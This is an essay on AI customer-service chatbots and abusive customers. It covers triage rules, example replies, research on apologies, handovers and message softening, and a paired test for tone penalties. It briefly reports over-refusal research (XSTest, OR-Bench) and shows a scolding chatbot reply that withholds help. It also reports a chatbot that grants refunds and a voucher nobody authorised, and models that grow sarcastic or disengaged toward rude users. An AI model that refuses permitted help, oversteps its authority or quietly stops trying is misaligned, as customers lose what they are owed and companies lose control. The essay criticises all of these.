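Anthropic first let Claude end chats in August 2025, more than a year before it told users not to be cruel. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes the evidence behind the feature. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company examined the model's stated preferences and behaviour and found a consistent aversion to harm. In simulated conversations, the model tended to end harmful chats when it could. The company also reported "apparent distress" in the model when real users sought harmful content.

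Anthropic's examples are requests for sexual content involving minors and for information that would enable large-scale violence or terrorism. The behaviour mostly appeared when users persisted with harmful requests or abuse after Claude had repeatedly refused and tried to redirect them. Those users are very different from someone who swears because a chatbot keeps giving her the wrong refund form. Even if the evidence justifies letting a model leave the conversations Anthropic describes, it offers little support for letting a billing chatbot leave a conversation with an angry customer.

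Claude's ability to end abusive conversations seems to have been hard to trigger at first. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that Claude kept chatting when a reporter tried to make it end the conversation. That was one informal attempt with models that are now old, but it fits Anthropic's statement that the vast majority of users would never notice the feature.

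### Rules for companies that build filters

Other parts of Anthropic's policy may apply to a shop that uses Claude to sort customer messages. The policy prohibits building "emotional recognition systems or techniques" that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It also prohibits using models to score people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour without notifying them or getting their consent. Both rules come from a section about surveillance, censorship and law enforcement, so Anthropic may not have had customer service in mind. Read literally, though, they could cover a filter that asks Claude how angry a customer is, or one that keeps a rudeness score for each account.

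The same section permits content moderation that doesn't serve one of the prohibited purposes. A shop would therefore be safer checking whether a message threatens a person than whether its writer is furious.

If a bank used Claude to recommend closing an abusive customer's credit line, Anthropic would require a qualified person to review the recommendation before the bank acted on it, and the bank would have to tell the customer about the AI's role. A company could sensibly adopt the same safeguards for any restriction that costs a customer money or cuts off an essential service.

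OpenAI has moved towards general principles. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

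These values give a model good reason to look past "This is bullshit" to the refund the customer wants. But they don't specify how many insults an employee should have to read, or whether one slur is enough to end a phone call. A company can leave some of that to judgment when a model is only choosing its next reply. When the company restricts someone's access, customers need to know the limits in advance, and two employees should reach the same decision about the same message. An insult filter with a fixed strength setting, like the one AWS sells, is more predictable than case-by-case judgment, but its confidence level for insults doesn't show whether a message also contains a complaint.

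### Five questions, in order

A company can turn the distinction between conduct and complaint into five questions, which a reviewer answers in this order:

1. Is there a credible threat to a person?
2. Is there a live request or grievance?
3. What is the hostility aimed at: a thing, a decision, the system, a person or a protected group?
4. Did it continue after a clear warning?
5. Would the proposed limit leave the complaint open?

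The first question is about threats because delay can be dangerous. A threat is more likely to be credible if it names a target, a time or a method, or if the writer has made threats before. A classifier's score is a poor substitute for these details, since even a threat to kill someone's plants can score highly. Software can search for possible threats, but a reviewer with some training should decide which are credible. The question also covers threats of self-harm, and people who make them need help and an open conversation. Whatever the reviewer decides, she goes on to the next question, because people who make threats can have valid complaints.

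A request or grievance is live if the company hasn't yet given it a substantive answer. A refusal with reasons is an answer, though the customer can reopen the matter by disputing the reasons or adding facts. Staff should record a live grievance before anyone acts on the customer's tone. Otherwise, in a case like the double charge, a reviewer who started with the insult might close the chat and never get to the $240.

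People can't excuse abuse by adding a request to it, because an unresolved request protects only the complaint. If someone writes "Refund me" under every message while degrading an employee for weeks, the company can stop him from contacting that employee and have someone else work out whether it owes him money.

The target of the hostility largely determines which response is justified:

| Target | With a live request or grievance | Without one |
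|---|---|---|
| A thing or a decision | Answer it and set no limit | Set no limit |
| The chatbot or other software | Answer it and set no limit | Warn, then end the chat if the insults continue |
| A person | Answer it, hide the insults from staff and warn; limit contact if they continue | Warn, then limit contact if the insults continue |
| A protected group | The same as for a person, but limit contact with staff sooner | The same as for a person, but limit contact sooner |

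The target of an insult is sometimes unclear. "You useless piece of junk" is aimed at software if the customer is writing to a chatbot, but at a person if a human agent has just taken over, and the customer may not know that the agent has joined. A company should tell customers who is reading before it treats an insult as an attack on an employee. "Whoever wrote this refund policy is a moron" refers to a person, but not one the customer could identify, so most reviewers would probably treat it as criticism of a decision.

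A warning is clear if it identifies the behaviour, states what will happen if it continues, and reaches the customer before the company acts. A stock block notice does none of these. Claude tries to redirect the conversation before it ends a chat, but that may not be enough either, because a user might not recognise a change of subject as a warning. Only hostility after the warning should count as persistence. But a company doesn't have to wait for a second credible threat before it protects someone.

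The last question is whether the company's limit leaves the complaint open. It does if the customer can still send evidence, a named person or team is responsible for replying, and the reply can reach her. Closing a chat passes this test if she receives a case number she can use elsewhere. Suspending her account fails if the account is the only place she can dispute the charge. If a limit fails, the company needs a different limit or another way for her to pursue the complaint.

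Software can help with most of this if it answers each question separately. A filter that combines the answers into one score would hide the difference between an insult with a refund request and an insult without one. With separate answers, an employee can see when the software found the insult but missed the request, and correct the mistake. A company should also test whether the model follows the written rule, because language models don't always do so.

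### Six hard messages

A filter might classify "Refund me by Friday or I'll see you in court, you crooks" as a threat because the word "or" is followed by something unpleasant. But the message threatens nobody's safety. Going to court is a lawful way to pursue a grievance, and "crooks" insults a company. The shop should place no limit on the customer and should treat the deadline as useful information. It may want its lawyers to take over, which is reasonable if they answer the complaint. Reviewers could disagree about whether "I'll sue, and I'll make sure Mark never works again" is a prediction about the lawsuit or intimidation of an employee. A warning about naming Mark would be proportionate, and the shop should keep the $240 claim open.

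The second message goes to a clinic's chatbot: "You've cancelled my appointment three times. I'll burn this place down." Most people who write this are probably exaggerating, but the clinic has patients inside and the writer knows where it is, so the software should pass the message to an employee immediately. "I'll burn this place down tonight after you close" deserves a faster and stronger response because it adds a time and suggests a plan.

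Reading a message has much smaller consequences than acting on it. Suppose one in 1,000 such messages is serious and an employee needs five minutes to assess each one. The clinic would spend about 83 hours of staff time to find each serious threat, which is a lot, but arguably worth it to prevent a fire. If it called the police about every message, then for each serious threat it would also report 999 people who were only exaggerating. Reviewers will differ about when to call the police, so the clinic should settle that with its security staff in advance. Whether or not it calls the police, the clinic still needs someone to find out why it cancelled three appointments.

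A valid complaint can contain a slur. A customer might write that a shop charged her twice and that an agent hung up on her, and use an ethnic slur for the agent. The shop should investigate both grievances, but it should also keep the slur from the agent and warn the customer, because she has attacked a person and a protected group. Some employers would stop taking her calls after one slur, while others would wait to see whether she used another. The stricter choice is defensible if she can continue in writing, because the limit then hardly hinders her complaint.

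A customer who is quoting a slur should not get a warning for it. "Your driver called me" followed by a slur is a report of racism, and a warning would punish the victim for describing what happened. A customer may also be using a reclaimed slur about herself. Current moderation systems have handled these badly, so an employee should read the sentence before anyone sends a warning.

A programmer asks an assistant to fix a script that deletes the wrong file. After the fifth failed answer he writes, "You brainless pile of garbage, I have told you FIVE TIMES, it's the wrong folder." His request is still unresolved and he is insulting software, so the assistant should try again or offer a different kind of help, without setting a limit. His message also contains the information needed to fix the script.

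If he then sends nothing but insults for an hour, reviewers could reasonably disagree. Some would say his request is still unanswered and he shouldn't have to repeat it. Others would say he has stopped trying to get the script fixed, so his behaviour now fits Anthropic's description of sustained cruelty without a purpose. The first view is safer for a company that wants to avoid missing complaints, but it requires software to check the conversation for his last unanswered request, because his latest message may not include it.

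The most dangerous of the six messages is polite: "Dana finishes at nine and walks to the car park alone. I do hope my refund arrives before then." It contains no insults or swear words, so a filter that looks for a hostile tone could easily let it through. But it names a person, a time and a place, and links her safety to the refund. The shop should protect Dana and report the threat immediately. It should also check whether it owes the refund, without putting any employee in contact with the writer.

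In the last case, the double-charged customer has received her $240 and an apology, but every evening for two weeks she opens the chat to tell the bot that it is worthless and deserves to suffer. She ignores several warnings and asks for nothing. Her conduct is close to what Anthropic's clause describes, and the shop can end these chats. A reviewer who thinks software can't be harmed might prefer to ignore her, though the chats would still use some computing. Another might wonder whether she is still waiting for an explanation of the second charge, and the bot can ask her once. Neither reviewer should close her account, because she may have a legitimate complaint about her next order.

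### Wordings that fail

Many policies would get these messages wrong because they describe how a reader reacts instead of what the writer did. The word "disrespectful," for example, makes sense in Perspective API's definition of toxicity, but in a rule about who can get a refund, it leaves the decision to whoever has the strictest idea of respect. Two employees could both understand the word and still disagree about whether "This is bullshit" is disrespectful.

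"Inappropriate" is worse because it doesn't specify what the message should be appropriate to. A manager could apply it to a slur, a threat to sue or a complaint about that manager.

| Wording | What goes wrong | A better version |
|---|---|---|
| "Disrespectful language" | Covers criticism and swearing about the service | "Insults to an employee that continue after a warning" |
| "Inappropriate messages" | Could cover anything staff dislike | A list of the prohibited acts |
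| "Threats" | Includes threats to sue, cancel or leave a bad review | "Threats to injure someone or to cause damage that could injure someone" |
| "Repeated contact" | Counts follow-ups to messages the company ignored | "Further messages about a point we have already answered, with no new facts or reasons" |
| "Profanity" | Is fairly clear but covers harmless messages | No rule against profanity as such |

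The entry for profanity shows that a rule can be easy to apply and still be wrong. A program can match a list of swear words almost perfectly, but it would stop the customer who writes "bullshit" and let through the message about Dana. "Credible" is harder to apply because people will disagree about it, but a rule about threats needs some such word to separate a plan from an exaggeration. Examples of plans and exaggerations next to the rule would help more than a longer definition.

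A shop could put most of this into a notice that customers can read before they write:

> If you threaten to hurt someone, we will act to protect them. If you use a slur against an employee, or keep insulting one after we ask you to stop, we may limit how you contact us. You may swear, criticise our decisions or tell us that you plan to sue. We won't limit your access for insulting the chatbot while your complaint is unanswered. If you keep insulting it after we have answered, despite a warning, it may end the chat. Whatever limit we set, we will give you a way to continue your complaint.

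## Responding to an angry user without dropping the complaint

After writing its rule about abuse, a shop still has to write its chatbot's replies. Of the double-charged customer's four messages, the last is the hardest to answer well: "You useless piece of junk, you charged me $240 twice. Refund one of the charges." A chatbot that responds to the insult first may never get to the refund, which the research on fairness suggests matters most to her.

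The following order suits a chatbot or a human agent, unless someone is in danger, in which case safety comes first.

1. Restate the grievance, including the amount, the order and how many times the customer has asked. She can then correct any misunderstanding. If her message is unclear, ask one question about the problem and none about the wording.
2. Act on the grievance, or tell her what the shop can't do. If the payment record confirms the second charge, refund it. If the chatbot has no power to issue refunds, name the team that does and give a deadline. If the charge is a temporary hold, explain when the bank should release it.
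3. Acknowledge the anger in one sentence that mentions what went wrong. "I'm sorry you had to ask four times" admits a failure by the shop, while "I understand your frustration" could go in any reply.
4. Set a limit on conduct only if the company's rule calls for one. If she has insulted an employee, ask her to stop, but don't make the refund depend on it.
5. Hand over to a person if the chatbot can't solve the problem, the customer asks for someone, or the message may report a danger. Pass on the facts so that she doesn't have to start again.
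6. Record the complaint before the chat ends. The record needs the request, the evidence, a deadline and the name of whoever is responsible. Software can open it at the first step, and a developer can make the command that closes a chat fail unless a case number exists.
7. Tell her how to contest the decision. She may want to dispute a refused refund, a restriction on her account or both, and the reviewer should be someone who made neither decision.

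### One good reply and two bad ones

If the payment record confirms the second charge and the chatbot can issue refunds, a good reply is short:

> We charged you $240 twice for order 4417. I've refunded the second charge, and the money should reach your card by Friday. I'm sorry you had to ask four times. Your case number is 20815, and I've emailed it to you. If the money hasn't arrived by Friday, or you think I've got something wrong, you can reply to that email and someone in our billing team will take over.

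The reply doesn't mention the insult, because the customer aimed it at software while asking for something she was owed. If the chatbot couldn't issue refunds, the second sentence could become "I can't issue refunds, so I've sent both payment records to our billing team, who will reply by noon tomorrow." The shop should promise a reply by noon only if the billing team can meet that deadline.

A scolding reply is worse, even with some sympathy at the start:

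> I understand how frustrating this must be! However, I can't help you while you use disrespectful language. Please rephrase your message and I'll be happy to assist.

This reply makes the refund depend on her manners, although she has already asked politely and got no answer. It also doesn't mention the $240, so she can't tell whether the chatbot has registered her request, and she has no case number to take elsewhere.

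A chatbot can also give in too easily:

> You're right, and I'm so sorry! This is unacceptable. I've refunded both charges and added a $50 voucher to your account.

The customer asked for one refund, but the shop has now given her the order for free. If its accounts team notices and charges her card again, she will have a new reason to complain. The shop has also rewarded her insult by giving her a voucher.

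### How human the chatbot should seem

Many companies give their chatbots a name, a face and a friendly manner. Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) found in *Blame the Bot* that this can backfire with angry customers. In one experiment, 197 people imagined they had bought a camera for a trip and received a broken one. Some read a version written to make them angry, in which the delivery was late and customer service had passed them from one employee to another. Everyone then used either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", which had a face and wrote in the first person. Participants who read the angry version gave Jamie 2.09 stars out of five and the plain chatbot 2.58. Those who read the neutral version rated Jamie slightly higher than the plain chatbot, but the difference wasn't significant.

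Anger, rather than unhappiness in general, seems to matter here. When the researchers ran the experiment with a sad story, participants rated the humanlike chatbot higher (2.53 stars against 1.90).

Crolic and colleagues think a humanlike chatbot raises people's expectations and then disappoints them, and that angry people are quicker to punish the company. In a later experiment, participants expected more of Jamie, the humanlike chatbot, beforehand (5.50 against 4.94 on a seven-point scale), though they rated the two chatbots' performance about the same afterwards. Angry participants were less willing to buy from the company if they had dealt with Jamie. But a test of whether expectations affected angry people more than calm ones found no significant difference, so the explanation is less certain than the drop in angry participants' willingness to buy.

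The harm disappeared when the chatbot clearly solved the problem. Angry participants then rated the company about the same with either design, but when the outcome was unclear, they rated it lower for using Jamie (4.28 against 5.06 out of seven). It also helped to warn people that the assistant was just a bot and ask them not to expect too much.

These participants imagined their anger and mostly chose from menus. The researchers also examined 34,639 rated chats from a telecoms company, in which angry customers who addressed the bot by name tended to be less satisfied. But customers rated under 8% of all chats, and the chats date from 2016 and 2017, well before current language models. Calling a modern chatbot Jamie would probably do little harm if it can issue the refund. A shop with a less capable chatbot should say plainly what it can do, and would gain more from letting it issue refunds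 than from giving it a face.

### Apologies and sympathy

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, compared three ways for a chatbot to apologise for its mistakes. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry", an explanatory apology described how the mistake happened, and an empathic apology focused on regret and the harm done. The 162 participants read short chats in which a fictional user noticed an error, and chose between two apologies with the same correction.

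They generally preferred explanations, but their preference depended on the mistake. When the chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to Alice and she asked whether it would have suggested the same to a boy, they favoured the empathic apology. When it had invented an academic reference, they had no clear preference.

A double charge is more like the remaining case, in which the chatbot gave the wrong time for a reservation. "Our payment page submitted your order twice" may therefore help more than another sentence of regret. But Alice was never furious, and the correction always worked, so we can't tell from the experiment how well an explanation calms someone who hasn't got their money back. The explanation also has to be true. A language model can easily make up a plausible cause for a billing fault it has no information about, so if the shop doesn't yet know the cause, the chatbot should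 say so.

Software may be unable to apologise at all. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) compares chatbots' apologies with the philosopher Nick Smith's ideal, in which the person apologising acknowledges the facts, accepts responsibility and expresses unconditional regret, among other things. A recorded apology on a bank's phone line has almost none of these features, and the paper argues that a chatbot's apology is usually longer than the recording but no better.

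A shop can avoid part of this problem by having the chatbot speak for the company. "We charged you twice" acknowledges the facts and places responsibility on the business that took the money, whether or not the software can feel regret. "I feel terrible about this" depends entirely on a feeling the customer has good reason to doubt.

Warm language may also fail to convince people that a chatbot has understood them. In *The Effect of Empathic Expression Levels in Virtual Human Interaction* (2025), 70 people spent 15 minutes in a counselling-style conversation with a virtual human. One version was neutral, another expressed empathy in words, and a third also responded to the user's facial expressions. Participants scored the third version higher than the neutral one on affective empathy, roughly the sense that someone shares your feelings. The three versions didn't differ significantly on cognitive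 empathy, the sense that someone understands you. People in a counselling session want different things from people seeking a refund, but the result fits the advice to keep sympathy to one sentence. Restating the two charges shows more directly that the chatbot has understood the problem.

### Talking to people about their behaviour

Some companies might want a chatbot to persuade rude customers to behave better. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Taming toxic talk*, working with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities. They invited people who had recently had a comment removed, if Perspective API also gave the comment a high toxicity score. They randomly assigned the 893 who agreed to either a control group, which had no conversation, or one of several groups that each talked to a different chatbot. Some chatbots told stories, others appealed to the community's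 norms, and others encouraged people to reflect on their online behavior.

Many participants talked to the chatbots in good faith, and some expressed remorse. But in the four weeks after moderators removed their comments, people offered a chatbot were no less toxic than the control group on any measure, including the average toxicity of their comments and whether they had another comment removed. People with a more toxic history, who had the most to change, were also more likely to have hostile conversations with the chatbots.

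Condescension annoyed participants most. The first chatbots asked people why they had written the removed comment, and many replied by defending it or complaining that the bot didn't know the context. "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" one person asked. The researchers then made the chatbots more casual and had them ask about online behaviour in general. The share of hostile conversations fell from 29% to 11%, and the share with some self-reflection rose from 12% to 34%. But fewer people accepted the new invitation (9% instead of 20%), so part of the improvement may come from a difference in who took part.

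The experiment gives a shop little reason to hope that a chatbot can teach customers to be polite, although it used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and a stronger model might be more tactful. The Reddit users had nothing at stake, whereas a customer who is waiting for $240 has much more reason to resent a lesson. If she has insulted an employee, a short warning is enough: "Please don't insult our staff. If it happens again, we'll continue your case by email only." This protects the employee whether or not it changes how the customer behaves elsewhere.

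### When to hand over to a person

An obvious rule is to pass angry customers to a human agent. The best evidence on how this works comes from *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of the workers to supervise an AI system that handled some standard problems on its own. They took over from the AI when an algorithm flagged a chat or when they thought it necessary, and they still handled all the chats that didn't go to the AI. The remaining workers handled all their chats without the AI.

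The AI made chats shorter on average and had little effect on how often customers came back with the same problem, but customers gave much lower ratings to the type of chat it handled. Workers who took over from the AI kept up the quality of service when the algorithm had flagged a problem that the AI couldn't solve, but did less well when it had flagged a customer's frustration. In chats flagged for frustration, they sent fewer messages, asked for less information and offered fewer solutions.

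Timing seems to be part of the reason. By the time the algorithm detected frustration, the customer had often been getting angrier for a while. When supervisors stepped in earlier on their own judgment, they put in more effort and quality declined less. But Alibaba randomised only which workers got the AI, not which chats they took over or when. The frustrated customers may simply have had harder problems.

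A shop should therefore be wary of using anger as its only trigger for a handover. The double-charged customer needed a person, or a chatbot that could refund her, after her first message went unanswered. If the shop waits for a high toxicity score, an agent won't reach her until her fourth message and will have three failures to make up for. Handing over after one failed attempt to solve the problem would be better, and would also avoid moving people up the queue for swearing. Anger can still be a backup trigger, since it may be the first sign that the chatbot has misunderstood something.

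Agents may also need some protection from anger that began with the chatbot. In *How Human is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) had people work with ChatGPT and then write an email to an imaginary subordinate who had made a mistake. Those told to blame ChatGPT for its answers wrote more hostile emails than those told to praise it. The comparison doesn't show whether blame made people harsher or praise made them kinder, but it is a reason to let an agent start with a written summary and a solution. A customer has less reason to be hostile if the agent's first message is "I've refunded the second charge".

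### Giving way and hitting back

The main part of that experiment tested whether expressing emotion to a model improves its work. Participants asked GPT-4o to draft a public statement for a toy company whose product had led to health complaints, and asked it twice to improve the draft. Some were told to sound angry, others to praise or blame the model, and a control group to stay neutral. Raters who didn't know which group a draft came from scored the improvement at 3.53 out of five after angry requests and 2.84 after neutral ones. Praise did at least as well as anger, at 3.70, while blame made no significant difference.

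This result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that rude prompts slightly lowered models' accuracy in exam-style tests, because the tasks are very different. A model can always put more into a redraft, whereas an exam question has a fixed answer. A refund should be more like the exam question. Giving an angry customer a better-written reply does no harm, but a chatbot free to decide on vouchers might give more to angry customers, as some human participants in the bank experiments did. Bernays and colleagues didn't test payments, but a company can largely remove this risk by calculating refunds from the payment record and a written policy, and leaving only the wording to the model.

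The opposite failure is to answer hostility with hostility. *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* describes a test using transcripts of five real arguments over parking spaces. The researchers gave ChatGPT each argument one turn at a time and asked for the next speaker's most plausible response. Overall, its responses were less impolite than the real ones, but they became ruder as the arguments went on, and one included a threat to scratch someone's car with a key. ChatGPT was rude by implication, for instance through sarcasm, in 27% of turns, compared with 9% for the people. Where one man had sworn at a driver, ChatGPT wrote, "I'm just pointing it out—it's called being considerate".

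ChatGPT was predicting what an angry stranger would say, not answering a user who had insulted it, so the result doesn't quite support the researchers' conclusion that a heated conversation can override a model's training to be polite. The chatbots in the Reddit experiment faced real hostility and never replied in anger. A support chatbot is thus unlikely to swear at the double-charged customer. It is more likely to write something like "As I have already explained, refunds require a valid reason", which contains no rude words but would annoy almost anyone. An output filter for toxicity would probably let this reply through.

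It is even harder to notice when a chatbot stays polite but stops trying to help. The parking paper cites an experiment by Quan and Chen in which ChatGPT was less engaged when responding to impolite prompts, much as Alibaba's workers were with frustrated customers. A reviewer can find nothing to object to in replies that are short and correct but useless, even though the customer still doesn't get her money.

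### Softening a message instead of blocking it

Software that rewrites hostile messages can protect staff without losing the request if it removes only the insults. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who complains angrily about a slow delivery. A keyword filter blocks his message because it contains words like "trash" or "idiot". An overly polite rewrite misleads the agent about how he feels. A good rewrite removes the insults but still makes his dissatisfaction clear.

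The researchers collected 1,556 hostile Chinese sentences and conversations, with rewrites corrected or approved by people, and tested 17 models on the same rewriting task. They warn that models tend to drift into "overly polite, customer-service-style rewrites", which happened in about 5% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. But for 16 of the 17 models, rewrites were more often still hostile, in 18% to 40% of cases. GPT-4o had the best balance, with 67% of its rewrites neither hostile nor too polite. An automatic classifier made these judgments, so the exact figures are uncertain.

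When people compared two rewrites of the same message, they preferred the one that kept the feeling over the polite one in 79 of 100 cases. The models did much worse on conversations in which hostility had built up over several turns, although the dataset contained few of these. That is a concern for customer service, where an angry complaint is often the latest of several messages. The researchers also excluded hate speech and serious personal attacks, so the results provide little evidence about the messages that staff most need protection from.

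Softening an angry message can remove facts along with the anger. Suppose a customer writes, "This is the THIRD fucking time. You took my $240 twice and now my rent has bounced. Fix it TODAY." An over-polite model might turn this into "Hello, could you please look into a possible duplicate charge?" The agent wouldn't know that she had written before, that her rent payment had bounced or that she needed an answer that day, and would reasonably put her behind other customers. A better version is "This is the third time I've asked. You charged me $240 twice, and my rent payment has bounced. I'm very angry and need this fixed today." This removes the swearing but keeps everything the agent needs to judge urgency.

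A rewrite could plausibly score well on the usual measures of meaning and still lose a deadline. Wang, Liu and colleagues, for example, checked whether rewrites kept their meaning by comparing numerical representations of the sentences, and every model scored above 92 out of 100. A company that softens messages should therefore extract the amount, the number of earlier contacts, any deadline and any sign of danger before rewriting, and show them next to the softened text. It should also tell the agent that software has changed the message, and keep the original a click away, as Language IO's tool for translated chats can do. It shouldn't soften threats at all for the person who has to assess them.

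Voice-softening applies the same idea to phone calls. Software changes the pitch or volume of an angry caller's voice before the agent hears it, but leaves the words alone. The caller's facts all get through, which is an advantage over rewriting. But people's voices also convey a lot that their words don't. A caller shouting because she is frightened may sound much like one shouting because a parcel is late, and software that calms both voices makes it harder to tell them apart. An agent on a bank's fraud line or at a clinic might miss panic, slurred speech or breathlessness.

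The risk of softening a caller's voice depends on the job. At a shop's billing desk, an agent can judge most cases from the payment record, so hiding the shouting probably does little harm. On a medical line, how the caller sounds may be part of the evidence, so it would be safer to leave calls unsoftened, give staff shorter shifts, and let them transfer abusive callers. In either setting, the agent needs a button that restores the real voice immediately. A softened voice may also lead the agent to answer too cheerfully, and the caller, who doesn't know about the software, may take that as mockery.

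### Letting people change or contest the decision

Another alternative to blocking is to let people adjust the filter. Computer scientists use the term "algorithmic recourse" for a person's ability to change a decision that a model has made about them. In the pilot study by Chien and colleagues, participants tried both a fixed threshold and a system that let them decide whether to see a model's reply if it scored between 0.35 and 0.7. The system also showed them which phrases had triggered the filter and let them allow similar phrases in future.

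Everyone who got the choice asked to see the reply. The filter acted half as often as under the fixed threshold, and the average usability score rose from 58.9 to 66.8 out of 100. Yet participants felt less able to change the chatbot's replies. The researchers suggest the choice may have led people to expect more control than they got. Neither result is very firm, because the analysis included only 27 people, all volunteers from Google DeepMind. Participants' comments are still useful to anyone writing a stock reply. Some felt "stonewalled" by it, and others started guessing which questions would avoid it. A blocked customer might likewise try different wording instead of explaining her problem.

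This design filters what a model writes, so a shop can't simply let customers use it to bypass a filter on their own messages. A customer who could raise the threshold for her insults would be deciding what a support agent has to read. The person who reads the words should have that choice. Customers could decide whether to see a chatbot's withheld reply, and each agent could decide how much swearing the filter softens. An agent who doesn't mind "bullshit" would then see most complaints as customers wrote them.

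A customer whom the shop has already blocked or restricted needs a way to appeal that avoids the filter that stopped her, since a threshold setting won't help her. If the appeal form scores her text, it may reject an appeal that quotes the message that got her blocked. The reviewer should see the original message, the messages before it and the state of the complaint, since a line of swearing looks very different after three unanswered requests. The billing team should continue processing the refund during the appeal.

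Some companies are legally required to provide part of this. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires all but small online platforms to let users challenge removed posts or suspended accounts, and platforms can't leave the review to software alone. The act mainly covers services that publish what users write, so it would apply to reviews on a marketplace but probably not to a private chat with a shop's bot. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to human involvement in many fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Automatically closing someone's bank account is far more likely to qualify than refusing a $240 refund. Other countries and industries have their own rules, so a company should check which apply before it lets software end a chat or restrict an account.

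A company can comply with such a rule and still make its human support useless. A phone number that appears only after the customer gets through the chatbot's steps doesn't help someone the chatbot has blocked, and an agent who can only repeat the chatbot's decision isn't reviewing it. The customer needs a contact she can find without logging in, and the person who answers needs the power to issue the refund.

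## Measuring how many complaints a filter suppresses

A filter's log shows how many messages were blocked, but not how many of those were complaints. The log also leaves out customers who got through but received a worse answer because they sounded angry. A company can measure both problems with a paired test and a log audit.

In the paired test, staff write each complaint twice, once calmly and once angrily, then send both versions to the company's own system and compare the answers. Only the tone differs, so the test shows whether tone changes what customers get. It can't show how many customers get worse answers because of their tone, since that depends on how many of them write angrily. The company needs a log audit to estimate that number. In the audit, people read a random sample of blocked conversations, count the complaints and use that count to estimate the total.

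### Writing the same grievance at several tones

The best starting material is a set of real complaints, both trivial and serious, with personal details removed. Staff then rewrite each one in several tones. The complaint about the double charge already has four versions: calm, angry, profane, and insulting to the chatbot.

Every version of the complaint has to contain the same facts and the same request. People who try to write angrily tend to add details ("this is the third time I've asked") or leave out the amount, and the chatbot might then answer differently because it has different information. A colleague can check that the versions match by listing the event, the amount and the request in each one without looking at the others.

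Staff should send each version in a new chat, through the same channel a customer would use. If they test only the language model, they will miss every message that an input classifier blocks. They also need test accounts with matching payment records so the chatbot can find the second $240. Zeng and colleagues found that insults build up over a session, so some test chats should begin with two or three unanswered requests.

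A scorer then marks each reply as useful or not. A reply is useful if it does what the customer asked, explains why the company can't, or passes the complaint to a team that can deal with it and gives the customer a case number. Block notices, requests to rephrase and sympathy alone are not useful. Scorers may be unintentionally harder on rude customers, so they should see the calm version of the request beside every reply, whichever version produced it.

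The tone penalty is the fall in the rate of useful answers when the same grievance is put angrily instead of calmly:

tone penalty = (useful answers when calm − useful answers when angry) ÷ number of grievances

Suppose a company tests 200 grievances, each written in a calm and an angry version. The calm versions get 188 useful answers (94%) and the angry versions get 164 (82%), so the tone penalty is 12 percentage points. These numbers are invented, as are those in the worked examples below.

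| | Useful answer when angry | No useful answer when angry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful answer when calm | 158 | 30 | 188 |
| No useful answer when calm | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

### Whether the penalty could be chance

Only the 36 grievances whose result differed between the calm and angry versions provide evidence about the effect of tone. Of the others, 158 got a useful answer both times and six never did. If tone made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, so about 18 grievances would do better when calm and 18 when angry. In fact, 30 did better when calm and six when angry.

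McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, measures how surprising such a split is. If *b* is the number of grievances that got a useful answer only when calm and *c* the number that got one only when angry, the test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 6)² ÷ 36 = 16

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 16 is strong evidence of a real effect. The exact version of the test treats the 36 changes as fair coin tosses, which would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 6 about seven times in 100,000.

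The company also needs a range for the penalty. With *n* grievances, the standard error of the penalty is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*, which here is √33.12 ÷ 200, or 2.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 18 points. Even at the low end, about six in every 100 angry customers would lose a useful answer they would have received if they had worded the complaint more calmly.

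The six grievances that got better results when worded angrily may have done so because the system sends angry customers to a human agent sooner, or because language models can give different replies to the same message. Staff can measure how often replies vary by sending the calm versions twice. If about six results change in each direction between the two calm runs, there is no reason to think that anger helped anyone.

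A company with 200 grievances can detect a large penalty but not a small one. Halving the margin of error to about three points would take roughly 800 grievances. Sending the same 200 messages ten times is easier, but it mostly reduces the noise from the model's varying replies, and the sample would still contain only 200 grievances.

Evaluators should measure the penalty separately for each tone, because a filter might ignore swearing and block every insult, and an average over all the angry versions would hide that. The right result depends on the company's own rule. If it allows customers to swear about the service, the penalty for "This is bullshit" should be close to zero.

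### Earlier tests of refusals and rudeness

Researchers have used similar comparisons to study over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) has 250 harmless prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and 200 harmful ones for contrast. OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2024) has 80,000 harmless prompts, including about 1,000 that were especially hard for models. Both are now mainly of historical interest because the models they showed to over-refuse are long out of date. FalseReject extended the approach in 2025, and more recent tests include Hu's *Safety-Flag* and the matched messages in eleven languages that Sabadin and colleagues used.

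Over-refusal tests mostly vary the topic of a request rather than how angry the person is, so a model could answer every harmless prompt in XSTest and still fail to help a customer who swears. But XSTest's harmful contrast prompts are worth copying, because without them a system that lets everything through would get a perfect score.

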